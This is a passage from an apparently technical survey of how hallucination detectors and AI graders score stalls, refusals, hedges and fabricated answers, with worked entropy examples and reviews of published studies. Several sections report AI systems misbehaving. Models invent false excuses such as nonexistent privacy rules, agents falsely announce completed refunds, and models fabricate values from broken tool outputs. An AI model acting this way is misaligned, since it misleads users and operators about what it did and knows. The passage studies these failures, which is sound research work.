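Real sets of samples can mix stalls and invented answers, as with the three replies of "NO ANSWER" among the guesses about *The Kill List*. If six of ten replies about Tarrow are stalls that give different reasons and the other four are different invented years, the entropy depends on how the program counts the stalls.

| Rule for stalls | Clusters | Entropy in nats |
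|---|---|---|
| All stalls form one cluster | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 |
| Drop the stalls | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| Each stall is its own cluster | ten of 1 | 2.30 |

One formula accounts for all three results. Let q be the share of stalls, Hₐ the entropy of the committed answers taken alone, and Hₛ the entropy of the stalls taken alone. The total is

H = h(q) + (1 − q)Hₐ + qHₛ, where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

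The term h(q) measures how evenly the replies divide between stalling and answering. In this example it is 0.673. The inventions contribute 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.555 and the stalls 0.6 × ln 6 = 1.075, for a total of 2.30. Putting the stalls in one cluster sets Hₛ to zero and leaves 1.23. Dropping the stalls leaves only Hₐ, which is 1.39.

If each stall counts as a separate answer, ten stalls have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as ten different invented answers, so the score doesn't show that the model stalled. Counting stalls separately can also make a well-informed model look ignorant. If five replies give the correct year, 1868, and five stall for different reasons, the entropy is 1.50 nats. A model that divides its answers 5, 3 and 2 among three years scores only 1.03, even though at least two of those years must be wrong.

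When all stalls are put in one cluster, frequent stalling looks like confidence. Nine stalls and one invented year have an entropy of 0.33 nats, the same as nine replies of 1868 and one of 1871. A model that goes from six stalls out of ten to nine therefore appears more certain of its answer, even though it now gives an answer only once.

Dropping the stalls hides how often they occurred. If nine replies are stalls and one gives 1871, only one answer remains, and the entropy is zero because there is no other answer to compare it with. If all ten replies are stalls, there is nothing to score. The maximum entropy also varies between questions because it depends on how many answers remain. It is 1.39 with four answers and 2.30 with ten.

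Reporting q and Hₐ separately avoids these problems. For the mixed set, this would show that 60% of the replies were stalls and that the remaining answers had an entropy of 1.39 nats. A person or program has to sort the replies into stalls and answers before measuring how much they vary.

### How published studies count refusals

Farquhar and colleagues handled refusals differently in the two parts of their *Nature* study. For the biographies, they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of GPT-4's new answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Without this rule, three replies of "unknown" and the original claim would form clusters of 3 and 1, with an entropy of 0.56 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for four replies.

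A good argument for this rule is that GPT-4 has already made the scored claim in the biography, so its failure to repeat the claim when asked gives some reason to doubt it. But the researchers also note that the generated questions weren't always well targeted. If a question misses the point of the claim, "unknown" may be an honest reply that doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. The list of phrases is also incomplete. "I don't know" contains none of the four, so it is clustered like any other answer.

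The rule also treats refusal as uncertainty, but a model may refuse because of a restriction even when it has the answer. *LUQ* reports that the few refusals by Gemini 1.0 Pro came mainly from restrictions on sensitive content and from regulation.

Farquhar and colleagues describe no special rule for stalls on the sentence-length questions, which produced the average AUROC of 0.79. GPT-4 judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. "I don't know" doesn't mean the same as "1868", so a stall counts as an error. This probably has little effect on the 0.79, because the models in those tests rarely refused.

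*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for calling a reply a hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, one claim that the reference answer doesn't support is enough. Under factual correctness, the reply must contradict the reference or contain a specific false claim. The paper classes the yes/no grading in the *Nature* study as reference faithfulness, along with the grading in four other detection papers that mostly measure word overlap with the reference. A plain "I don't know" shares no words with "1868", so it fails those tests, but it makes no specific claim that could be false.

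Other studies leave stalls out. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*Small Updates, Big Doubts*, 2026) tested how further training on question answering affects hallucination detectors. Their grader, GPT-5-mini, could label a reply YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and they discarded the questions labelled UNKNOWN because there were few. Llama 3.2 3B refused 106 of 1,805 Google-search questions (5.9%) before the extra training and only 3 after one version of it. The trained model's score therefore includes at least 103 questions that the original model's score omits. If the original model stalled on hard questions, discarding them made it look more accurate than it was.

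Stalls are discarded only when they are the reply being graded. The ten samples used to compute the entropy are compared by two-way entailment as usual, so a question can stay in the test even if some of its samples are stalls.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals and false answers the same label because it aims to find a correct response where one exists. To check that refusals didn't dominate the label, the researchers counted replies containing phrases such as "don't know" and "can't". They found few, and the count was slightly too high because it included a reply about the song "Can't Hold Me Down".

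*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) separates refusals from hallucinations but counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even if the model hedges or happens to be right. Kim and colleagues count both hedged guesses and refusals as expressed uncertainty. The table applies these studies' rules to three replies about Tarrow, who was born in 1868.

| Study | "I don't know." | "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1871." | "1871." |
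|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length tests | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Hu and colleagues | left out | wrong or left out | wrong |
| *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* | refusal | hallucination | hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues | expressed uncertainty | expressed uncertainty | hallucination |

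The entry "wrong or left out" reflects the difficulty of grading some replies. Hu and colleagues compared their grader with people on 100 replies and found one disagreement, over an off-topic, wrong reply that contained the words "I don't know". The grader labelled it UNKNOWN, but the people labelled it incorrect.

A stall can also count as a success. For questions about things that don't exist, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) scores a reply 1 if it admits to not knowing the thing and 0 if it makes something up. This scoring choice alone can raise or lower a detector's AUROC, as it did when a sixth person was added to the earlier example.

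How hedges are counted can reverse the verdict on a system. *MARO* (2026) compares several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, including ten with no answer in the reports. One system refused all ten cleanly, and another refused none cleanly. The second system appears to abstain correctly if hedges count as abstentions, but appears to answer unsupported questions with confidence if they count as answers. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but the reversal comes from the coding rule, not from chance.

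### Stalls in SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT has the same problem, even though it doesn't use clusters. In its yes/no version, a sample that stalls doesn't support the sentence under test, so it raises that sentence's hallucination score as much as a contradiction would.

Suppose the main reply correctly gives 1868. Five of the 20 samples also give 1868, and the other 15 are stalls. The score is 15/20, or 0.75, and it would be the same if those 15 samples had named other years. Manakul and colleagues assign an intermediate value of 0.5 only in the rare cases where the judge outputs something other than yes or no. If they also assigned it to samples that neither support nor contradict the sentence, the score would fall to 0.375 for the stalls and stay at 0.75 for the conflicting years.

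The contradiction version can go wrong even when its judge correctly classifies a stall as neutral. Suppose the judge's raw scores are 3 for neutral, −3 for entailment and −2 for contradiction. With all three options, the probability of neutral is 0.99. But the method leaves out the neutral option, so the probability of contradiction becomes e⁻² / (e⁻³ + e⁻²), or 0.73.

The main reply can also be a stall. If it is "I have no reliable date for him" and 18 of the 20 samples give a year, the yes/no score is at least 0.9, so the method flags a reply that contains no invented facts.

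These cases probably had little effect on the published results, because Manakul and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and a name, which a model is more likely to continue than to refuse.

### Sorting errors by asking again

Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating stalls and confident errors as one category. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

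Their alternative is a re-elicitation test. If a model answers the original question incorrectly, the researchers ask it again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, without adding any hints. The question then gets one of three labels:

- A recoverable error (their "semantic illusion") if any version produces the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty, if no version produces the right answer and the model declines or hedges on at least one.
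- A persistent error (their "confabulation") if the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty.

Each label covers all of a model's replies to the different versions of a question. A question is labeled a recoverable error if the model answers 1868 to one version and "I don't know" to the rest. It is labeled expressed uncertainty if the model says "I don't know" to one version and invents a year for the rest.

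The researchers ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with trivia and other short factual questions. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with several instructions and five decoding settings. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with an agreement of 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ten versions of a question can still miss some of what the model knows. For a typical recoverable error, Llama answered only 13% of the versions correctly. If each version independently had that chance of success, all ten would fail about 25% of the time, and all 30 in a larger set would fail about 1.5% of the time. Adding versions can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the rate of persistent errors as an upper bound on what the model can't be prompted to recall.

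### Which errors the detectors flagged

The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows the average results for the seven that estimate uncertainty. The labels in the upper half come from instructions that ask only for an answer, while those in the lower half also take into account an instruction that permits "I don't know".

| | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed uncertainty |
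|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Mean suspicion score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **With permission to say "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean suspicion score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Expressed uncertainty got the highest mean score in both halves, although by the researchers' definition it isn't a hallucination. When models were allowed to say "I don't know", most of the persistent errors became expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the few persistent errors that models still made.

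Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The 0.61 figure is based on only 2% of the errors. Scores also vary widely across the seven methods, with standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.29, several times the 0.07 gap between expressed uncertainty and persistent errors. Some of that spread could come from methods using the scale differently, so counting how many methods rank expressed uncertainty highest would be more informative than averaging their scores.

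Another explanation for the 0.57 is that the detectors used only the original prompt, while the labels depend on every version of the question. By definition, a persistent error under the answer-only instructions means the model answered the original prompt wrongly and without hedging. Almost all the questions in the expanded category started out as persistent errors, so their high scores mostly belong to confident wrong answers that the model would withdraw at least once if the prompt allowed it.

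The table implies an average score of about 0.56 for the persistent errors that moved and 0.42 for those that stayed. On this reading, the detectors were useful because they gave higher suspicion scores to answers the model would abandon than to answers it would keep giving.

The results also provide little evidence about repeated sampling in particular. Semantic entropy wasn't among the 14 methods. Three of the seven uncertainty-based methods look for consistency across several outputs: SelfCheckGPT; IRIS, which also reads the model's internal states; and a third method that searches for contradictions between a model's statements. The appendix gives results for groups of methods, but no group consists only of methods that resample the same prompt.

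SelfCheckGPT appears in several of these groups. One group pairs it with SECA, which searches for rewordings that cause errors, because both examine how answers vary between equivalent prompts. With answer-only instructions, this group detected persistent errors almost as often as recoverable ones. With permission to decline, its detection of recoverable errors fell from about 76% to 67% as the researchers used more paraphrases to assign the labels. SelfCheckGPT is also in the group of methods that check a reply after the model has written it. This group detected expressed uncertainty better than the other groups defined by when a method acts. That result is consistent with the idea that sampling methods flag stalls, but SelfCheckGPT's contribution can't be separated from that of the other method in each group.

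The three labels are more clearly useful for deciding how to handle an error. The uncertainty-based correction methods fixed 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected and only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the persistent errors.

### The cost of permission to decline

Kim and colleagues found that the model would withdraw many of its answers if permitted to say "I don't know", but their shares cover only questions that it had answered incorrectly. The shares don't show how many right answers the same instruction would turn into stalls, so the instruction may not be an improvement overall.

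*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) shows that this loss can be large. The researchers gave models the same problems with and without an "Unknown" option. On FLD, a set of logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 78.4% without the option. With it, the model chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of the problems and its accuracy fell to 53.0%. It answered only the remaining 4.6% wrongly, so at least 20.8% of the problems must have gone from right to "Unknown". At least about half of the stalls were therefore on problems the model had answered correctly without the option, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

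The effect depends heavily on the task. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the same model chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time, and its accuracy barely changed. Reports of how often a model stalls should therefore include the exact instruction it was given, just as reports of how often its answers disagree should include the temperature.

### Does it matter if a detector flags stalls?

For some purposes, flagging a stall does no harm. Whether a model invents Tarrow's birth year or declines to give it, the user still doesn't have a reliable date and should look elsewhere. Similarly, a program that passes difficult questions to a larger model or a person should pass on both stalls and inventions.

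The objection is weaker when the score is used to judge a detector. Let s be the share of stalls among the replies that a grader marks as wrong. The AUROC is then a weighted average:

AUROC = s × AUROC(stalls) + (1 − s) × AUROC(wrong answers)

Each term on the right-hand side compares one kind of reply with the correct answers. A detector that can't tell wrong answers from correct ones has an AUROC of 0.5 on that comparison. If half of the replies marked wrong are stalls and the detector ranks all of them above the correct answers, its overall AUROC is 0.75. It still can't help a user decide which answers to believe, and the user can recognise "I don't know" without a detector.

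The share of stalls varies enough between models to distort comparisons between them. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a reply that matched the subject on 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, and they abstained on the rest. If a grader marked every abstention wrong, these stalls would make up 51% of Llama's errors and 4% of Gemma's. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 for false answers and 0.95 for stalls with both models. Its overall AUROC would be 0.83 for Llama and 0.71 for Gemma, even though it separates false answers from correct ones equally well in both.

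The same grading would give both models an error rate of 61.2%, even though Gemma gave false information almost twice as often. A developer who trained a model to reduce that error rate would have no reason to prefer admitting ignorance to guessing, and a guess would sometimes be right.

Using disagreement to compare models can be even worse. A model that stalls about Tarrow in ten different ways can score 2.30 nats, while one that wrongly answers 1871 ten times scores zero, so choosing the lower score would favor the model that is wrong.

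Something similar happens with entropy measured token by token within a single reply, though this is a different measure from disagreement between samples. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examines a geometry problem that leaves out information needed to solve it. The original model assumed a standard version of the problem, fixed the radius and calculated an answer, with low entropy through much of its reasoning. A version trained to abstain declined to solve the problem and had higher entropy, especially where it referred to the missing information. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of error would therefore be more likely to flag the abstention than the answer based on an invented assumption.

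Acting on the warnings can also suppress right answers. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that withholds an answer if a model's samples disagree. On trivia questions, the rule cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 11.3%, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. With Qwen2.5-3B, wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 1.7%, but right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%, which means the rule turned nearly three-quarters of them into stalls.

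## Grading a response: honest stall, false stall or fabrication

A disagreement score can't separate stalls from fabrications, so a grader has to read the replies and label them. In most studies the grader, also called a judge, is a second language model that receives the question, the reply and the reference answer. With these it can accept "1868" as Tarrow's birth year. But if one reply is "1871" and another is "I am not allowed to give out dates of birth", the reference answer shows only that neither is correct.

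Each finer distinction takes more evidence.

| What the grader sees | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|
| The reference answer and whether the reply matches it | Right answers from everything else |
| The full wording of the reply | Committed answers from stalls |
| The prompt, with any documents and tool outputs | Values that this material supports from values that it doesn't |
| The tools the model had and the rules it was under | Honest stalls from false ones |

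None of this shows what the model learned in training, so some researchers build tests from fictional records that only a tool can supply.

A grader that lacks this evidence has to rely on how the reply sounds. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined customer-service agents on tasks where a program checks the final state of a database. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by announcing success, such as a refund that was not in the database. Five judge models read transcripts under several prompts, and none separated these runs from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing phrases raised the judges' completion scores whether or not the agent had done the job. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.43 for a judge on similar tasks,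 where success depends on the database and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

### Tools that return nothing usable

Sethi and colleagues, whose account-balance test supplied the earlier examples of stalls and fabrications, gave their judge both the tool's output and a description of what the tool could do. Their benchmark has 1,024 requests, with eight for each combination of 16 fictional internal systems (such as banking, staff records and flights) and eight kinds of tool failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call the tool at least once, but every call returned the same unusable output.

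The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose one of four labels. The examples are for a tool that returns "#Zx!!" as the balance.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report (an honest stall) | Withholds the value and gives a reason that the evidence supports | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
| Unfaithful refusal (a false stall) | Withholds the value and gives a reason that the evidence doesn't support | "I am not able to access account balances." |
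| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" or "The current balance is #Zx!!" |

The judge needs the tool's output because "$4,182.30" would be an honest answer if the tool had returned that figure. It also needs the tool's description because "I am not able to access account balances" would be true if the tool returned only postal addresses.

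The benchmark included truthful refusals of this kind. In 336 of the 1,024 requests, the model had to find something outside the tool's described purpose, so a refusal on those grounds was truthful. A human annotator reviewed ten such refusals that the judge had labelled unfaithful and rejected all ten labels. The paper attributes this error to judges that can't see the tool's description. But it also states that its own judge received the description, so supplying the evidence may not be enough to make a judge use it. The main results exclude the 336 requests and cover the other 688.

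### When the model fabricated

When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, there were many more fabrications but fewer false stalls than with the neutral prompt. With that instruction, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, of which 96 were fabrications and one was a false stall. With the neutral prompt, there were 58 fabrications and 12 false stalls.

The kind of failure mattered far more than the prompt. Each row below covers 86 requests under the first prompt.

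| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

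The model reliably reported a failure when the tool reported one. It did worst when the tool reported success but returned something else in place of a real value.

The 45.3% probably overstates the harm, because this scheme counts passing on the tool's output unchanged as fabrication. A user can see that something is missing from "The balance is [REDACTED]", but not from a made-up figure such as "$4,182.30".

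Sethi and colleagues counted labels but did not measure how much the answers varied, so their results don't show whether fabrications varied more than honest reports. The two forms of fabrication would probably vary by different amounts, since a model that passes on "#Zx!!" gives the same value each time, while invented balances can change.

### Declaring whether retrieval worked

The researchers then changed the prompt to require the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or 6 of the 688. The change improved 92 replies and made one worse. Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a status to declare, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers infer that the model needed a named alternative to answering. They also audited nine agent frameworks (software kits for building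 agents), none of which includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompt of one of them, CrewAI, cut dishonest replies from 28.29% to 6.09% on systems held back for testing.

A program can also check for the line easily. The judge labelled more than 99.6% of replies honest when the model declared a failure, but the model fabricated in nearly half of the replies that left the line out. The researchers also saw replies that correctly said "FAILED" and then gave a false excuse. Every tool in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A fair test of the instruction would include tools that work.

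All these figures depend on the judge, which was checked against one annotator's labels for only 30 replies. On the replies within the tool's scope, the two agreed 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). With at most 30 replies, 94.4% must mean 17 out of 18, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 73% to almost 100%. The judge also found all ten fabrications in the sample, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten matching samples. Errors on this scale are unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 45.3%, but they could easily change a rate as small as 0.87%.

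### Invented reasons

False stalls were rare in that study, but the prompt can make them more common. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models tools that reported success but returned no usable data. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 replies was a false stall. When Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy and not to share restricted information, 15 of 380 were. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. In one reply, a model declined to give a patient's allergies "due to privacy and security protocols", although no rule covered that record.

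A model told to protect confidential information might reasonably treat a medical record as confidential. But the excuse was still untrue, because the model had called the tool and received nothing usable. An operator who read it would think a privacy rule had worked, when the tool was broken.

Singh also reports fabrication in 56.6% of replies under the neutral prompt, but much of that figure depends on counting replies like "there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821" as fabrications. She counts "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. If a tool returns a success status and an empty list, saying that there is no data is close to what the tool returned.

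False stalls also occur in ordinary trivia, where models have no tools. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, asked models who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award. One model replied that it was hard to give the name because there were no clear records, although records show that it was Sumi Jo. The usual grading prompt sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the grader marked this one "not attempted", the same grade as a plain "I don't know". Ko and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that replies with an invented reason count as incorrect, as do irrelevant answers and gibberish. For one model's replies, the grader's agreement with experts on which were stalls and which were errors rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. Much of the gain probably came from telling the grader which rule the experts were following.

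*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is more lenient, and its grading prompt counts "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. In one of its examples, a model says it can't find a Colombian footballer "in the major soccer databases I have access to". The benchmark tests models without tools, so the model probably had no databases to search. A grader could check this against a list of the model's tools, but not against the reference answer, which is the player's full name.

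Haas and colleagues found such cases by running the grader ten times on each reply at a temperature of 2, then reading the replies on which its grades conflicted most. Recurring types included soft refusals and claims that information doesn't exist.

### Can hedging words replace the grader?

Scanning a reply for words such as "perhaps" or "I think" takes much less work than checking it against evidence. If models hedged their guesses and stated without hedging only what they knew, a reader could spot a fabrication from its wording.

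In May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* with five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people coded the replies.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a warning triggered by hedges would miss most errors and flag some right answers. Hedging predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the models rarely hedged, even when a question was missing a key detail. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

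The coding scheme grouped "likely" with plain statements because it treated the word as milder than a hedge, so some of the 75.3% did express slight uncertainty. The researchers had also planned to ask the questions repeatedly and compare the answers' wording with their consistency, but they did not do this.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did compare hedges with repeated samples, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They scored each sentence by drawing K more replies and counting the number, c, that contradicted it:

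confidence = 1 − c / K

Averaging this over every sentence containing "I think" shows how much confidence the phrase expresses in one model on one task. The method works even if a model uses a phrase differently from people, as long as it does so consistently.

Most models did not use different hedges to mark consistently different levels of confidence. Within a task, average confidence was similar across hedges, and the confidence behind a given hedge changed from one task to another. The ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly stable across tasks mainly because it included sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. The presence of a hedge is therefore a better indicator of a model's confidence than the choice of hedge.

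Stalls complicate this score too. Suppose a model answers "I think 1868" and then stalls in all ten further samples. None of the stalls contradicts 1868, so the confidence is 1, even though the model never repeats the year. SelfCheckGPT's yes/no score would count the same ten stalls as evidence against 1868.

Even if a model hedged perfectly, a grader would still need a reference answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a model's wording faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, even if the answer is wrong. By that standard, a model that answers 1871 ten times without hedging is faithful, although 1871 is incorrect. In tool use, Sethi and colleagues' judge labeled only one of 5,111 replies "hedged", so a grader would have had almost no hedging to consider.

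### Where graders go wrong

Hedges can also mislead the grader. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had marked correct. Llama 3 8B, acting as the judge, accepted 95.0% of one set of these answers without the hedge and only 47.8% with it. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. The hedges did not sway human judges. These models are old, but small graders are still tempting because they are cheap.

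Graders also confuse stalls with answers, and counting an answer as a stall makes a model look more cautious than it is. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded 100 of its own replies to unanswerable questions, and its grades matched a person's on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it labeled the reply a stall and the person did not. The judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026) differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, and it labeled all 4 as stalls.

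When a judge makes errors in both directions, they can cancel out in the total. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge labeled 44% of 200 replies as stalls and people labeled 46%, but their labels differed on 11% of the replies. The judge labeled some direct answers as stalls and missed some stalls that only denied the question's premise. Such a judge may be good enough for estimating how often a model stalls, but it is less suitable for sorting ten replies to one question, where a single mistake changes both the share of stalls and the entropy of the remaining answers.

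### Checking a grader against people

The share of labels on which a grader and a person agree can look high by chance alone. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random at their usual rates. In each invented case below, a grader and a person agree on 196 of 200 replies.

| Replies with the label, according to the person | What the grader does | Agreement | Kappa |
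|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stalls | Misses 2 and wrongly adds 2 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 4 false stalls | Finds 2 and wrongly adds 2 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 4 false stalls | Never uses the label | 98% | 0 |

The last row resembles a problem Sethi and colleagues had with a second judge model, which they dropped because it never labelled a reply as an unfaithful refusal. When most replies get the same label, kappa can also be low or unstable even though the raters nearly always agree, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement as well. Agreement between people is a useful baseline, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each judge's kappa with an average of 0.801 for human raters.

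Graders can make self-consistent errors too, so a verdict that a grader repeats is not necessarily right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judge models choose the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95, but it was also among the most biased towards replies in a particular position.

Raters can also agree closely because they share a mistake. Sadi and colleagues' two raters reached a kappa of 0.853 on correctness while both were marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own written rules. The researchers noticed this before the final analysis and relabelled 247 replies as stalls, 238 of them to incomplete questions. Without that correction, the error rate on the incomplete questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%.

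The choice of replies to check matters too, because a random sample can miss a rare label completely. Singh's first check covered 30 replies and included no false stalls. The annotator could also see the judge's labels, so their perfect agreement was uninformative. For the second round, Singh took all 16 replies that the judge had labelled as false stalls, mixed them with 16 others and hid the labels. The annotator confirmed 15 of the 16 false-stall labels. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used a broader sample of 300 replies, which covered questions that called for a stall, questions that didn't, and both verdicts of a preliminary judge. Half of the replies were used to improve the judge and the other half to test it.

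Singh's second round also shows why the replies without the label need checking. The annotator found one false stall among the 16 such replies in that round. If the same share of the remaining 760 replies in her study were false stalls, the judge would have missed nearly 50, three times as many as it found. A sample of 16 replies is too small to support that estimate or rule it out.

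## Establishing what the model could have known

If a model is asked when Edmund Tarrow was born and replies "I have no reliable date for him," whether that reply is true depends on what information the model had. The parish baptismal record settles when he was born, but it doesn't show whether the model had reliable information about the date.

A question is answerable for a particular model if training or the prompt gave that model enough information to answer it. The table shows how to interpret a reply depending on whether the question is answerable.

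| Reply | The model had the information | The model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no reliable date for him." | False stall | Honest stall |
| 1868 | Knowledge | Lucky guess |
| 1871 | Error despite the information | Fabrication, unless the model learned the wrong year |

A model that withholds answers it has should answer more often. But if the model lacks the information, developers would only make it fabricate more by pushing it to answer.

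### When the right option is on the list

Some studies count an abstention as false without testing what the model knew. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 194 multiple-choice questions, each about a finding from a research paper on the Arctic. Every question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering." In one version of each question, one of the four answers was right. In the other, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one. They counted every abstention in the first version as false, and by that rule ChatGPT Astra abstained falsely in 63.0% of its responses and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra in none.

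A model can be unable to identify the right answer even when it is among the options, just as few people could pick out a single finding from a paper they hadn't read. The published accuracy figures imply that, when the right option was present, Astra chose it in about 34% of responses and chose a wrong one in about 3%. Terra, which always answered, was right in about 52% and wrong in 48%. Astra may have abstained on questions it could have answered, or it may have abstained because the questions were obscure and it didn't know the answers.

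### Pain in the voice but not in the words

To be sure that a model stalls because it doesn't know the answer, a researcher needs a case in which it couldn't have known. De and Pavuluri (2026) built one in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* from recordings of 51 people who read aloud while holding one hand in cold or warm water. The participants read standard neutral sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," and every few sentences they said how much pain they felt. The dataset applies each rating to the sentences just before it.

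The sentences came in random order, so the reader's level of pain shouldn't have affected their wording, though it might have affected the reader's voice. De and Pavuluri checked both by training the same simple classifier, a logistic regression, on the neutral sentences in two ways: once using 15 measurements of the sound, such as energy and pitch, and once using which words were in the transcript. The classifier had to distinguish sentences read in pain from those read without it, for speakers it had not been trained on.

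| What the classifier received | AUC (the same measure as AUROC) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Words in the transcript | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.50 |

Speech-recognition software keeps the words and discards the sound. A language model that receives only the transcript of a neutral sentence therefore has no basis for a pain score. Any score it gives confidently is fabricated, even if it happens to match the speaker's own rating.

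De and Pavuluri gave such transcripts to seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, the models also read transcripts in which the speaker stated a rating, and they extracted the number correctly 93.9 to 100% of the time. A model that had trouble with the neutral sentences was therefore not simply unable to read transcripts or unwilling to give pain scores.

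With cooperative prompts, which did not pressure the models to answer, six of the seven models abstained on 99 to 100% of the neutral transcripts, and Llama abstained on 91%. The paper's abstract describes all seven as statistically indistinguishable in this condition, but in its own tests Llama differed significantly from each of the others. When the prompt no longer mentioned that abstaining was acceptable, Llama's abstention rate fell to 58%.

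### Under pressure

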